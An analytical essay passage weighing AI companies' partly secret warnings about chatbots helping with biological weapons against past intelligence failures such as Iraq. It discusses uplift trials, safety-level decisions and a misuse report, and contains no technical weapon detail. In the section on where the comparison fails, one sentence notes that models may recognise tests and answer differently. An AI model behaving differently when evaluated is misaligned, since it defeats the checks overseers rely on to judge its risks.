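Bollfrass points out that legislative inquiries and newspapers investigate failures much more than routine successes. Someone who knows only about Pearl Harbor and Iraq will probably underestimate how accurate intelligence agencies are.

The eleven claims in the table are not a fair sample either. Most came from American officials, and all were important enough for inspectors, courts or historians to investigate. Four of the eleven were inflated, but that share is not a reliable estimate of how often governments exaggerate. To estimate that rate, and so the 40 percent in the legislator's calculation, a researcher would need to list public claims before anyone knew how they would turn out, and include the minor ones.

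The studies of accuracy do not provide this number, because they mostly grade what analysts wrote for officials. Leaders then choose which of those judgments to announce. If they prefer the most alarming ones, the judgments the public hears will be less accurate overall than those the agencies produced, even if no analyst exaggerated.

It is also easier to confirm a true claim than to disprove a false one. A single discovery, such as 73 tonnes of uranium metal behind a wall in Syria, can confirm that a programme existed. Investigators had to search occupied Iraq and question its scientists to show that it had no mobile germ factories. Without the invasion, that claim might still be unresolved.

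## What the cases imply for undisclosed warnings about AI and biological weapons

Since 2023, the companies that make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have warned that these models may help people make biological weapons. They publish their conclusions and some test scores but withhold much of the evidence. Most of the warnings concern uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to do a harmful task. The best public evidence suggests that the models of mid-2025 gave beginners at most modest help in a laboratory. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory test of how much newer models would help a trained biologist.

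### What the companies keep back

Companies withhold some evidence because it could help someone make a weapon. To prove that a model gives dangerous advice, a company would have to show the advice. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a newspaper some of his conversations with chatbots but thought others were too dangerous to share, according to Dance in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*. The marking scheme for an uplift trial is sensitive too, because it lists what a workable plan must contain. Test questions stay secret partly because, once they are online, a model may pick up the answers in training and score well just by repeating them.

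Governments classify some of their own evaluations and much of what they know about possible attackers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic, the maker of Claude, admitting in February 2026 that it had limited understanding of the people who might misuse its models, "partly because of information access restrictions". So a company that issues a warning may not have seen all the evidence either.

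These reasons do not justify every omission. Without revealing any biology, a company could say how many people took part in a trial, how it chose them and how widely their scores varied.

### Warnings from 2023 to 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave an early warning to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes his forecast of a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out large biological attacks. Fox News reported that he told the senators Anthropic had studied the question for six months with biosecurity experts, and that some steps in making a weapon required knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic described the study in general terms but did not publish the questions, the model's answers or the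 missing steps.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic later said it did this as a precaution, because it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop biological weapons. In the trial behind the decision, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic published the scores but not the plans or the full marking scheme.

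OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it rated its new ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company published test results but kept many of the questions and answers private. By December, according to Transformer, OpenAI was describing a newer model, GPT-5.2, as "on the cusp" of giving novices such help.

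In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not need the next level of safeguards, which it had not yet officially defined. Outsiders could hardly check this judgment without knowing what would have counted as failing. In June the company's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

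Most of these statements are more open about uncertainty than the public case against Iraq was, and in that respect they are closer to the 2008 briefing on the Syrian reactor.

### Five researchers who used Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) makes a different kind of claim, about what people had done with its models. It describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. One, which Anthropic's filters blocked, involved a grant application for work at a military institute to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals got mostly clerical help from older, weaker models. Another user had Claude Opus 5 draft a whole grant application on relatives of smallpox in about an hour. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, and the filters barely interfered.

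Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and many technical details. It said the people were working scientists, that it did not claim they intended harm, and that naming them could endanger them. Officials in the earlier cases mostly kept secrets to protect their own sources. Anthropic's secrecy also protects the scientists, but it prevents anyone else from looking up their publications and funding.

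The claim grew stronger as others repeated it. Anthropic wrote that the cases were not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". But Andrew Weber, a biosecurity expert who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, said nobody could tell from the report whether the research had any connection to a weapons programme.

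In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson, a virologist who campaigns against risky virus research, quotes Koblentz but objects that conscientious researchers do not hide their identity. His objection is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic does not sell its service in the countries concerned. Any scientist there who wanted to use Claude would have had to hide their location, whether they were working on a vaccine or a weapon. It is more suspicious that one researcher told Claude to keep a toxin's identity vague in progress reports for a national programme, though a scientist might also do this to protect unpublished work.

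Anthropic also compares the cases to Biopreparat, where many scientists did not know that their work was for weapons. The comparison is fair as a caution, but innocent-looking research is not evidence of a hidden programme just because a hidden programme would produce it. American analysts made that mistake about Iraq's alleged germ trucks.

### The randomised laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested uplift openly. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, from June to August 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Without being taught laboratory techniques, participants had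 to work out how to do five tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly hindered the beginners or more than doubled their chance of success. The AI group did get further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet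 group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot.

The trial was less informative than planned because so few people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to do so. They calculate that, at the actual rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Suppose a reader had thought a doubling and no effect equally likely, and the test had a 5 percent chance of a false positive. The lack of a significant difference should lower her belief in the doubling only from 50 to about 40 percent. If she had instead thought a tripling and no effect equally likely, her belief in the tripling should fall to about 22 percent.

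The result is also weak evidence about later models, since even GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks of the trial. The participants were beginners working alone, so the trial did not measure how much AI would help an experienced virologist. On the other hand, a real attempt would be harder, because the participants did not have to obtain materials or build a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

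AI seems to help more with written tasks. A 2026 study by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues found that novices using language models were about four times as accurate on biology questions as those without them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that PhD-level biologists using its models scored 0.64 out of 1 when planning hypothetical biological catastrophes, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable.

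### Applying the lessons of the earlier cases

Amodei's 2023 warning was a forecast, the kind of claim with the worst record in the earlier cases, and it remains unresolved. He predicted a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI models would become capable of helping with a large attack. That period ended in July 2026 with no publicly known large attack that used AI, but models could have become capable without anyone using them for one. "Substantial risk" also has no agreed odds, much the same problem Sherman Kent had with "serious possibility". The laboratory trial is evidence against the forecast for beginners in mid-2025, but not for experts or for 2026.

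Claims about existing models are easier to test, but they differ on who the models would help. The 2025 statements were about people with little training, while Anthropic's June 2026 judgment was about well-resourced groups. A trial with beginners therefore cannot refute the 2026 judgment, and better scores among experts would not confirm the 2025 statements.

Anthropic's wording has also become firmer. In September 2026 it wrote that, for its current models, the evidence was "no longer certain" and it could not give its earlier assurance. In October it told prospective investors in a stock-market filing that its best models "have demonstrated" capabilities that could give malicious actors "meaningful assistance", according to *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. American statements about Iraq's germ trucks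 hardened in a similar way. AI models have improved since 2025, but no published biological result explains the change between September and October. A likelier reason is that investors can sue a company for leaving a risk out of such a filing.

Most of the warnings are weakest where they infer from a model's test score that it could help someone make a weapon. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that in one common test, models look for errors inserted into public laboratory instructions. An attacker could read the correct version. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on harder questions about laboratory problems. Yet o3 was among the models in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where beginners gained little. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, while novices often cannot. If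 so, the high scores may be a better guide to the danger from biologists than to the danger from beginners.

Agreement among companies is weaker evidence than it seems. They use some of the same tests, so a flawed test could mislead all of them. Their reports also seldom record which employees disagreed, whereas intelligence estimates recorded dissent in footnotes. There is plenty of dissent outside the companies. Alexander Titus, a biotechnology specialist, told a Senate forum that Congress needed more evidence on how much AI adds to existing risks, though he acknowledged that nobody can prove a risk is absent. War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* takes a middle position, arguing that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter known viruses but cannot invent a virus from nothing or replace the materials and equipment needed to make one.

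Outsiders have had useful but limited access. Hong and colleagues could use unfiltered models, which ordinary customers cannot. Weber could read Anthropic's report early, but the company had chosen the five cases in it. For context, it reported that a 30-day search of accounts linked to adversarial states had found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### Where the comparison fails

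Researchers could test Claude without waiting for a government to fall. A second team can put the same questions to the same model within days, whereas belief in the missile gap lasted four years. The team can repeat the test only while the company keeps the old model running and lets the testers switch off its filters. Companies replace their models every few months, so a careful trial may be out of date when it is published, as the 2025 trial was.

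A company that warns about its own model can let inspectors examine it at any time, so it has less excuse for saying that outsiders cannot check than a government warning about something a hostile state is hiding. Inspectors could still miss some of what the model can do, because models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being tested and may then answer differently.

Uplift is also harder to find than a missile. Inspectors in Syria could weigh the uranium, but uplift is the difference between what people achieve with AI and what they would have achieved without it. It depends on their skill, their tools and what is already online. Measuring it therefore requires a comparison group, which none of the five cases had. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist whom Wain-Hobson quotes, saw nothing in the cases that was impossible without AI, although he thought AI put the methods within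 reach of more people.

An AI company's interests are harder to interpret than the Air Force's were in the Cold War. The Air Force gained only from high estimates of Soviet bombers, whereas an AI company can gain from alarm, which makes its product look powerful, and from reassurance, which helps to sell it. Berliner Zeitung's *OpenAI und Claude im Biolabor* notes that the firms warning about biological risks are also investing in biology. Anthropic reportedly paid about $400 million in shares for a biotechnology start-up and has opened its own laboratory. Its September report concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, which Anthropic could run and charge for. These interests do not show that the company's warnings or reassurances are false, but they make both poor evidence on their own.

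The two kinds of error also come to light differently. If a company wrongly says that a model is safe, the public may find out only after an attack, and investigators might never learn whether the attacker had used AI. A false alarm may never come to light, because a year without attacks could mean either that the safeguards worked or that there was no danger. Abbot Smith had the same problem when scoring intelligence estimates.

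### The case for heeding the warnings

The companies have direct access to the models and can see how people use them. Some of their actions also cost them money. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept protein design and other research abilities out of general access in its most capable model, although drug companies want these abilities. Officials have also underestimated some secret programmes in the past, including Soviet biological weapons and Iraq's nuclear effort.

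Acting on a warning doesn't require believing its highest figures. Some precautions are inexpensive and would be useful even if AI added nothing to the risk. Invading Iraq, by contrast, was very expensive and made sense only if the weapons existed. One inexpensive precaution is to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their orders for dangerous sequences. Transformer reports that no American law required this as of February 2026. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a letter in June asking Congress for tighter controls.

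### The case for discounting them

Biological attacks are extremely rare, although American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Lack of knowledge may therefore not be what stops most people, in which case a better source of knowledge would change little. The only large laboratory trial found no significant benefit. *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, from Homeland Security News Wire, takes the danger seriously but acknowledges that no public evidence shows an AI agent starting a weapons project by itself.

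Readers can discount the companies' warnings without thinking the companies are lying. The companies may sincerely believe a plausible theory that suits them, as the Air Force officers who forecast hundreds of Bison bombers did. Acting on a false alarm also does harm. Filters that block dangerous questions also block vaccine researchers, and one scientist whom Wain-Hobson quotes worries that companies such as Anthropic can decide which research is dangerous and "just shut it down".

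The two sides disagree mainly about something researchers could measure. A trial like that of Hong and colleagues, with current models and some experienced biologists, would test the warnings of 2026 much better than another round of secret questions. It could again use a harmless virus, so that researchers could publish most of the results. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab that might run such a trial. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* puts the lab's funding at £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies whose warnings the lab would be testing may supply two-thirds of its money.
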